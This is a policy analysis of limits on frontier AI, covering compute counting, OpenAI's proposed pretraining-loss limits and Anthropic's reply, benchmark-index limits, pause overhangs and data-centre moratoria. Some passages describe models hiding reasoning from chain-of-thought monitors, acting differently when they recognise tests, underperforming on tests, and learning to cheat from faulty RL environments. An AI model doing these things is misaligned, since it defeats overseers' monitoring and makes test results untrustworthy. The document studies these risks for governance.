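### Counting reinforcement learning

The 6 in the rule of thumb for pretraining also applies to reinforcement learning, but the model first has to generate its attempts for a checker to score. That adds about two operations per parameter for each token generated:

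reinforcement learning compute ≈ parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens trained on)

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes ten attempts at each of 10 million tasks, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating these 10^12 tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 6 × 10^23, for a total of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is eight times what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would allow for further training of an existing model, but less than 1% of California's threshold.

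Developers often discard most of a model's attempts. If this developer trained on only a tenth of the generated tokens, the updates would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and more than three quarters of the compute would go into generating attempts. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the parameters would miss that share. A law that includes reinforcement learning in its total, as California's does, therefore needs to specify whether it counts discarded attempts and the compute a second model uses to score attempts.

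Even a complete count treats a FLOP of reinforcement learning like a FLOP of pretraining, although in 2024 and 2025 a FLOP of reinforcement learning added much more capability. A developer just below a ceiling on the total could shrink its pretraining run a little and use the freed compute for reinforcement learning. One remedy, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is a separate limit on post-training, set at a tenth of the limit on a full run. Nobody has shown that a tenth is the right ratio, and the right ratio probably changes as the easy gains run out.

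### Counting inference compute

Reasoning models need more compute each time they answer. The same model performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^16 to reason for 100,000. Even at that length, the company could produce 50 billion answers before using 10^27 FLOP. No plausible compute ceiling on a single model would limit how long it reasons, so a developer barred from training a better model can still get better answers from the old one by running it longer.

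A government could instead limit a company's total computing, but that would restrict customers as much as researchers. A narrower rule would count inference only when the company uses it to develop AI, for example when thousands of copies of a model write code and run experiments. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses should count. They want to restrict the compute that AI companies use to improve capabilities, while still allowing safety research, some product development and access for outside users.

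Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities work as exempt, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activity as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up AI. They suggest dropping some exemptions if the categories prove too hard to police. The simplest version counts everything the company does, which leaves the least room for argument but takes compute away from safety research.

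They think it doesn't matter how the rule classifies work that needs little compute. This may be the weakest part of the scheme, since a company could lose most of its research compute and still find some valuable improvements. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the pretraining innovations in his sample under a drastic compute cap. But an auditor can't examine every small experiment, so nearly any workable rule will exempt experiments below some amount of compute.

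### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Each later limit would have its own milestone.

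Pachocki thinks of pretraining as the stage that creates a model's intelligence, and of reinforcement learning and prompting as ways of drawing out abilities that are already there. On this view, the surprising new abilities come from lower loss. The essay gives these examples, to which the table adds the typical probability of the correct token:

| Log-perplexity | Correct token's typical probability | Associated abilities |
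|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before they began to solve them one after another, following an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. AI systems would then find ways to pretrain better models, which would find more improvements. Pachocki doesn't expect work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

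Mowshowitz accepts the account of what happened but doubts how much of it the lower loss explains, since reinforcement learning and almost everything else about the models also improved at the same time. Even if the link is real, nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. Anyone who sets a limit at 0.70 must therefore do so without knowing what lies beyond it. The reason to stop there is that it comes before the next expected jump.

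Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to IT之家, Kaplan agreed and added that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. The progress that a loss limit measures therefore also makes the existing monitors less reliable.

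A limit in that window could take effect soon. OpenAI's loss fell from around 0.90 in December 2025 to 0.76 no later than November 2026. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about five months.

#### Advantages over a compute ceiling

A loss limit doesn't need separate adjustments for better pretraining methods. If developers learn to reach a loss of 0.70 with a third of the compute, they hit the limit sooner, and no official has to decide how much more efficient training has become. Tenobrus, a METR employee commenting in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason but wasn't sure it was the right measure.

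A developer can also watch the loss fall during a training run and stop before it crosses the limit, which isn't possible with an ability that appears only after months of post-training.

#### The four weaknesses Pachocki admits

Companies train on different data and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. A difference in tokenizers alone can change a score by as much as years of progress would. If one company's tokenizer splits a text into 20% fewer tokens, each token carries 25% more information on average, and an equally good model will score 1.00 instead of 0.80. On OpenAI's scale, that is most of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems.

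Microsoft has shown that developers can compare losses directly if they use the same tokenizer and test on the same text. It uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text. The loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that developers with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text rather than per token. They would still have to agree on a text and keep it out of all their training data.

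Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. A regulator can explain why it restricts a model that breaks into computer networks, but would find it harder to explain why a score of 0.70 is acceptable and 0.69 is not. Third, perplexity leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including the reasoning that has greatly improved recent models.

The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and equal reductions matter more as a model approaches this floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.50, but 55% if it were 0.65. Successive limits set at even intervals could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in capability.

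#### The follow-up by Altman and Brockman

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety improved, and safeguards would have to be in place before developers crossed each one. The Infobae opinion column *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) objects that they named a candidate measure but no number, deadline or arbiter, and gave governments no role.

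Those gaps matter more than the choice of measure. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, and the essay doesn't propose it as the first limit. The proposal doesn't constrain any developer as long as nobody has set a limit or decided who judges the monitoring milestone.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and included Anthropic's own loss curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. The two curves can't show which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the curves' shapes are comparable.

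Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

#### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
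| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised the capability score by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. Under a loss limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have trained o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. A capability score limit of 140 would have allowed GPT-4.5 but not o3.

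A compute ceiling could lead to the same mistake, because OpenAI used more compute for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-5. Both measures describe the size and quality of the pretrained model but not what the developer has done with it since.

Someone who shares Pachocki's view could reply that it was right for the limit to stop GPT-4.5 first. If pretraining creates latent ability, GPT-4.5 had more of it than o3, but OpenAI had not yet drawn it out. With the same reinforcement learning as o3, GPT-4.5 might have beaten it. This is a reasonable argument for limiting pretraining before anyone knows how capable a model can become.

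But it also makes the limit much harder to set. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability, not an upper one, so a safe limit has to leave room for whatever developers might later get out of the model. In 2023 hardly anyone could have predicted how much more capability OpenAI would get from models with GPT-4's loss. A regulator who set a limit by testing GPT-4o would have been wrong by 22 points within about a year.

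#### Making the number look worse

Developers normally try to lower their models' loss, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to raise it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that developers could change their training to raise the reported loss without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

If the official test consisted of code, as OpenAI's did, a developer could cheat by holding most code back until after the measurement, reporting a poor score, and then teaching the model to program. Pachocki warns in a footnote that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general ability would suggest because of what OpenAI trained them on. A test on a secret mixture of texts would be harder to cheat, and inspectors could also measure the model again after all later training. However, post-training changes how a model predicts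 ordinary text and can raise its loss even as its abilities improve, which makes the second measurement less reliable.

#### More reinforcement learning

If a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the checker measures, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

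Kaplan also cites automated misalignment scores for four of Anthropic's latest models. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the pretrained models get larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If size caused the improvement, a limit on pretraining would worsen behaviour by pushing developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. But four models from one company are too few to show that size is the cause, and Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

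Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also highlights Kaplan's point that developers could use the wait to look for better training methods. They could do this under a compute ceiling too, but under a loss limit, better pretraining wouldn't let them train a stronger base model during the wait. It would mainly make the next step faster once the limit rose.

#### What Kaplan would measure

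Kaplan recommends that developers keep sharing their loss and also track the finished model's capability on a benchmark index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor, and these measurements could accompany it.

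These measures are a better fit than loss for the danger that both companies describe. If the worry is that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise it, the direct things to watch are how much AI speeds up research and how well it can evade monitors. Both are hard to measure, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

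Evasion is also hard to test because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect from a model trying to look good. The test scores still helped rank the models, but a legal limit on evasion would need more than a ranking.

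### Limits on benchmark scores

In 2023, during the first debates about compute limits, one suggestion was to measure models' capability with a basket of benchmarks, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods. A rule could then limit how fast the combined score rose, whatever mix of compute, data and methods produced it.

A simple average of benchmark scores would soon have stopped measuring progress. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the exam's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Someone using MMLU alone would have concluded that progress had almost ended while reasoning models were advancing rapidly.

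The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits them all to the known results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Officials could add harder benchmarks to the existing scale by using the scores of models tested on both old and new ones.

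Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero, and allows for known errors in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in about 40% of its questions. Epoch also takes each model's best result across different amounts of thinking, so the index includes at least some of the benefit of inference compute, which a ceiling on training compute does not cover.

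Even so, the index isn't precise enough for a strict limit. Epoch's score for GPT-5.5 Pro is 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, that interval covers nearly five months of progress. A developer whose model scored just above a limit could argue that the model might be below it.

The score also depends on who chooses the benchmarks. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for its own use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Too few results link the internal and public benchmarks to make the two sets of scores comparable. A limit of 160 would mean different things on the two scales, so the rule would have to name one index and one body to maintain it.

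### How the three measures compare

A regulator choosing between compute, loss and a benchmark index would want a measure that it can determine before training starts, that outsiders can check, that developers can't easily manipulate, and that rises as models become more dangerous.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Benchmark index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training? | Yes, closely | As a forecast, then measurable during the run | No |
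| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, from chips and company records | Only with access to the base model and a shared test | Yes for released models; only with access for internal ones |
| How could a developer game it? | Leave out some runs or learn from a larger model | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Make the model underperform or hide its best settings |
| Does it track danger? | Weakly | As a lower bound on general ability | Better, but an average can hide one dangerous skill |

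Compute is the most useful of the three for prevention but does worst on danger, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests.

The benchmark index comes closest to measuring what people care about, but its score is available last, when the developer may already be using the model for research or someone may have stolen it. Testing at intervals during reinforcement learning would help, because the developer could stop partway. The rule would then need a safety margin, since the next few weeks of training might add several points to the score.

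The index can also miss specific dangers. A company could train a model that is only average overall but exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and its index score would hardly reflect that. Regulators would need separate tests for particular dangers, each with its own limit. Developers can game these tests, like the index, by training a model to fail certain kinds of question. An auditor who can briefly retrain the model has some chance of recovering the hidden ability, but much less if they can only send it questions.

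Loss comes between the other two in timing, and it is the only one of the three that automatically accounts for better pretraining. It may be most useful as an alarm during training. If a run's loss drops well below the forecast, the developer learns that the pretrained model is stronger than expected for its compute, and can test it before starting months of reinforcement learning.

The measures therefore work better in sequence than as alternatives. A compute threshold well below the frontier would identify the runs inspectors need to know about, an unexpected fall in loss would trigger early tests, and permission to use the model would depend on test results after post-training. Such a system would catch a model like o3, which a ceiling on compute or loss alone could miss. It would also require far more access to the companies than counting their chips does, and it would not limit developers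 outside the agreement.

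## Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

Chip makers can keep improving their chips while a limit on training compute is in force. When the limit ends, or someone breaks it, developers might suddenly be able to train a far larger model than any before. This unused capacity is called an overhang, and some critics think it would make a pause more dangerous than no pause.

Their argument depends on four claims:

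1. Chips and money keep accumulating while the limit is in force.
2. Researchers keep finding better training methods.
3. Developers use everything they have stored up at once when the limit ends or someone breaks it.
4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

*AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose's essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains one of the fullest statements of the argument that a pause stores up a sudden jump. Belrose expects a real pause to leave chip development unrestricted because chips have so many other uses. Chip performance per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, and so increase 16-fold after ten years and 256-fold after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain for training.

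*Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) compares two simple models of what happens after a pause ends. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause sets them back two years and there is no jump. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual outcome would fall between the two.

### How large the gap becomes

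The potential jump in training compute depends on how much faster developers' capacity grows than the limit:

gap in OOMs = gap at the start + (yearly growth in capacity − yearly growth in the limit) × years

Suppose developers could increase their largest run by 0.5 OOMs a year, Nardo's figure for the industry in 2023. After a two-year pause with a fixed ceiling on training compute, they could train a model with ten times the permitted amount. If the ceiling rose by 0.2 OOMs a year instead, they could train one with four times the permitted amount.

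| Growth in the largest run developers could train | Six-month fixed pause | Two-year fixed pause | Two years under a ceiling rising 0.2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 OOMs a year (Epoch AI's current trend) | 2.2× | 25× | 10× |
| 0.5 OOMs a year (Nardo's figure) | 1.8× | 10× | 4× |
| 0.15 OOMs a year (better chips, constant spending) | 1.2× | 2× | No gap |

The table assumes that the limit starts at the largest run developers can already manage. Nardo's ceiling would have started 1.2 OOMs below GPT-4, so after two years the gap would have been 1.8 OOMs, or about 60-fold. Most of that overhang comes from the ceiling's early anchor, which is also what makes it a moratorium.

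Even if developers catch up completely after a pause, they only get to where they would have been without it, but the worry is that they would get there too fast.

### Whether chips and money keep accumulating

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys improved only about 1.4-fold. If budgets stopped rising, the largest systems would have about twice as much computing power after a two-year pause, rather than nearly 13 times as much.

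A ban on larger runs would remove one reason to raise those budgets. Investors may lose interest even without a ban. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

Still, companies also buy chips to serve customers, which a training limit doesn't stop. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest cloud companies could spend $1.1 trillion in 2027. A fall in demand would also make chips cheaper. One commenter on Nesov's post estimated that data centres would cost 30–60% less if Nvidia lost most of its profit margin, which would let the same budget buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much computing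 power.

Chips that are busy serving customers are harder to use for a sudden training run. Suppose a company's stock of chips grows tenfold during a pause, but the share it can spare for training falls to a quarter of what it was because customers rely on the rest. The largest training run it could start at short notice then grows only 2.5-fold. The company could still cut off its customers, and a government that seized the chips wouldn't have to worry about losing customers.

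Belrose adds that better chips would strengthen existing models during the pause by letting them try more ideas and check their own work. This would make a training limit less effective, but it would also make the eventual jump less abrupt, since people would already have seen some of the gains.

### Whether better methods accumulate too

A ceiling on training compute leaves few new methods waiting to be used, because developers can use most of them within the limit. Only those that need larger runs have to wait. A complete halt to training would leave far more methods unused until it ended.

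A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* described a less obvious danger, an "efficiency overhang". Developers who can count on more compute every year may neglect difficult ways to save it. A limit on compute would force them to look for these methods, some of which might also work in much larger runs. Once the limit ended, developers could be ahead of where they would have been without it. As evidence, the reader pointed to how gradually researchers had moved to shorter number formats, which need less compute.

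Stein-Perlman doubted this, because companies already have strong reasons to look for such savings and can't easily reassign staff who build larger clusters to inventing better methods. Neither side had much evidence, but the possibility deserves attention because it is the only version of the argument in which a pause could make the most capable models arrive sooner, rather than just bunch progress together.

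In a short pause, algorithms would probably keep improving almost as fast as before. The commenter on Nesov's post who made the estimate about Nvidia's margins also guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

### Whether developers would use everything at once

Even with the chips ready, a developer needs months to train a large model, and probably longer to do it well. Stein-Perlman expects a 10^28 FLOP run to go better if the developer had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. A developer coming out of a pause would have missed that practice.

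Governments could also raise the limit gradually. After a two-year fixed pause with capacity growing 0.5 OOMs a year, capacity would be one OOM above the limit. To close that gap over the next four years, the limit would have to rise by 0.75 OOMs a year, because capacity would keep growing in the meantime. Training compute would then grow 5.6-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. Belrose also argues, without giving numbers, that a gradual release would mean faster growth than developers would have had without a pause. But 5.6-fold a year is close to the rate Epoch AI estimates for recent years, so growth that fast would hardly be unprecedented.

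Belrose doubts that governments would manage such an orderly exit. If some countries stayed outside the pause and began to catch up, the others would face pressure to end it quickly. Stein-Perlman therefore wants governments to decide in advance what follows a ceiling, such as safety audits of large runs or a limit that rises gradually. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, similarly argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) against planning for one pause after which "the dam breaks". He would have developers meet safety standards before each new stage.

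#### Guarding an overhang

Someone might also break the limit while it is in force. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could match the leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, which would lengthen both times.

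In 2023, one of Nardo's readers wanted the ceiling to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The reader argued that a slower rise would create a large permanent overhang, which someone could use to race ahead. Another reader replied that Nardo's ceiling already rose fast enough, since it doubles every 18 months. The first agreed, but warned that chips might improve faster once AI systems helped to design them.

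However, Nardo's ceiling would rise only slightly faster than chips improve, so an overhang would remain for decades. Moore's law amounts to 0.15 OOMs a year, so a ceiling rising by 0.2 OOMs a year would take 20 years to close a tenfold gap. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.17 OOMs a year for chips, it would take more than 30. Both figures assume that spending stays constant. If spending rises, the gap may never close.

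A third reader thought this might be acceptable because keeping defectors from exploiting an overhang could be easier than very quickly solving alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend). That seems plausible for a few years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for about that long, but he sees continued algorithmic progress as a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades.

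### What happened with other technologies

If pauses usually stored up jumps, other technologies should provide examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found none. The search covered several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies of possible sudden advances and a database of 135 technologies. To count as an example, a technology had to show steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth that was driven by better inputs and carried it back to the old trend.

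The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, significant progress did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once a jet-powered car took the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years. But they didn't quite reach the old trend line, and another pause followed. Few people spend serious money on land speed records, and if the field had been more important, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car years earlier.

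Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but their pause had a technical cause. Engineers had to make three changes at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth, while most earlier steps had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists invented new designs. Neither case shows what happens when a government forbids progress and later allows it.

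Prohibition in the United States is closer to a legal pause. The government banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger couldn't find comparable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

In other fields, people don't expect lifting restrictions to make up for all the lost progress. Nuclear reactors, for example, were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, but nobody predicts the drop of about a millionfold that would return reactors to their old trend line.

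Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences stopped experiments with recombinant DNA, and the Asilomar conference replaced the ban with strict guidelines the following year. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back quickly. If the banned technology is a major market for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly. AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, whereas jet engine makers never depended on racing cars.

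One possible counterexample raised in the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* is the US navy between the world wars, a period that includes the Washington Naval Treaty. The reply was that no other great power's navy showed the same pattern and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump. The study is good evidence against the view that a jump is inevitable, but weaker evidence that one won't happen. Very few technologies have been completely banned and then had the ban completely repealed while their main input kept improving, and Stein-Perlman doubts that a close parallel to AI exists. Some of Heninger's reasons also assume that the ban never fully ends, so they offer little reassurance about a temporary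 pause.

### How dangerous a jump would be

Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. Researchers make AI safer by testing each generation of models and correcting what goes wrong, and they can use well-tested models to help with the next generation. After a jump, they would have less time to test and correct the new models, and the well-tested older models might be too weak to help.

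Belrose also doubts that researchers would make good use of the pause, because they would have no stronger models to study. Belrose argues that alignment research before GPT-3 was largely theory that later proved of little use. Developments since then partly support this view. Some of the problems that worry OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, such as models' growing ability to control their written reasoning, became clear only in models much stronger than GPT-4.

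But increasing compute tenfold raises ability by much less than tenfold. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 points to a model's capability score, while frontier models gained 0.55 points a year. A developer that used the whole gap left by a two-year pause would therefore gain about eight months of ordinary progress in a single training run. With the other Llama families they tried, the gain ranges from five to eleven months.

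For a short pause, this makes the overhang seem a modest drawback. Society would get two years to prepare, followed by one unusually large step. A ten-year pause with capacity growing 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would be more worrying, since the same formula gives a jump of about three and a half years' progress. That estimate extends the formula far beyond its data, and an average score can hide an abrupt change in one dangerous skill. The jump would also be larger if compute matters as much as Mertens and colleagues found.

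Stein-Perlman's main concern is that a pause could give safety researchers extra time too early. They can do most with it when models are close to being dangerous, because by then they know more about what they are dealing with. A pause that gave them two years with weak models but left them less time in that later period could do more harm than good.

### Why limits on data centres behave differently

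A training ceiling lets companies keep buying chips they can't use for larger runs. A ban on building data centres largely prevents that stockpile. When the ban ends, developers still have to build the data centres and connect them to the grid, which takes about two years for a gigawatt site. Stein-Perlman notes that policies that raise the cost of compute clearly don't create an overhang, and a construction ban works much the same way.

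Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the broadest American proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts (roughly 20,000 H100s) with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. Companies could not build new data centres, keep building unfinished ones or upgrade existing ones. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centres, and had expressly terminated it.

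The ban on upgrades limits the overhang by stopping companies from replacing old chips with faster ones during the pause. Companies could still buy better chips once the moratorium ended, though, and could install them in existing buildings sooner than they could construct new buildings.

The bill does not limit training at sites already in operation. At the capacity Lee estimated for December 2025, Microsoft's Atlanta site could train a model in nine months with more than four times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. The federal moratorium would not stop the next training run to set a compute record, but it would make later records much harder to set.

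#### State and local bans

Cities and counties acted first. St. Charles, Missouri, banned data-centre construction for a year in August 2025, and by March 2026 lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed temporary bans, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the number of local measures, including ordinary regulations, rose from 28 in December 2025 to nearly 600 a year later.

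New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centres in July 2026. It covers centres of 50 megawatts or more and lasts one year, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that this bill was still on its way to the governor in early December.

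New York's ban barely affects the national total. Getlen gives the state's existing capacity as 205 megawatts, against 17,378 in Virginia and 7,036 in Texas, and developers can build elsewhere. Texas matters more because nearly 100,000 megawatts are planned there. *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an opinion column by Lacalle (2026), reports that the Texas governor paused grid approvals for centres of 75 megawatts or more in August 2026 and environmental permits in September. It says almost 20% of planned American capacity is at risk of delay.

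Lacalle fears that such bans would let China catch up. China does build quickly, but according to the column, its main constraint is access to advanced chips, and an American construction ban wouldn't remove that constraint. The federal bill would also prohibit exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, though companies could still move projects to countries that already had chips or could make their own.

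Most state and local bans respond to concerns about electricity bills, water and land, so officials will lift them once they have rules for those problems, whether or not AI has become safer. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes many of the bans as a way to give officials time to write lasting rules, much as Heninger would predict. But developers have challenged some bans in court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs, so bans could also end abruptly.

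#### What a construction ban leaves alone

Developers can keep improving software without building new data centres. They can train better models in existing ones, or get more out of a finished model by giving it better tools, clearer instructions and automatic checks on its work. Much of this is ordinary code and text, which no inspector could spot from outside.

The work still takes computing time, especially when developers test many versions or run large teams of AI agents, so a shortage of chips would eventually slow it, perhaps after the two or three years that Nesov's commenter guessed for training methods. A construction ban would probably leave a smaller overhang than a training ceiling, but it would take longer to slow AI down.

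## Stopping at a threshold or slowing growth

A government that wants more time before the next models arrive can cap the compute used in training runs, or let it keep growing at a slower rate. The time each option gains depends on how far ahead one looks.

### When a run of 10^27 FLOP would have arrived

Suppose the rules had taken effect in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Nardo put GPT-4's training compute at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the growth of the largest runs at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP is 1.55 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's, so at that rate developers would have reached it in 3.1 years without a limit.

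| Rule from March 2023 | First run of 10^27 FLOP | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | April 2026 | None |
| Six-month halt, then 0.5 OOMs a year | October 2026 | 6 months |
| Five-year halt, then 0.5 OOMs a year | April 2031 | 5 years |
| 0.2 OOMs a year from GPT-4's level | About the start of 2031 | 4.7 years |
| 0.2 OOMs a year from Nardo's 2022 anchor | Start of 2037 | 10.7 years |
| Halt until someone proves that larger models are safe | No date | Unknown |

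These dates are calculated from raw compute alone, without accounting for better training methods or any catching up after a halt. The first row is close to what happened, since OpenAI appears to have used almost 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

A halt delays every later model by the same amount, the length of the halt. Slower growth delays a model by more the larger it is. For a model D orders of magnitude above the starting point, cutting growth from 0.5 to 0.2 OOMs a year gives

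delay in years = D / 0.2 − D / 0.5 = 3 × D

or three years for every tenfold increase in compute. A model about one and a half times the size of GPT-4 would arrive six months late, the same as under a six-month halt. Anything larger would arrive later under slower growth than under the halt.

A halt and slower growth also add time at different points. Starting from GPT-4's level, a five-year halt and slower growth would have delayed a 10^27 FLOP training run by about the same amount. But in March 2028, just before the halt ended, developers would still have had nothing larger than GPT-4, while under slower growth they could have been using ten times its compute. The choice therefore depends partly on whether an extra year is more valuable while models are weak or once they are strong.

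### What researchers would do with the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a serious degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, go wrong in instructive ways. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

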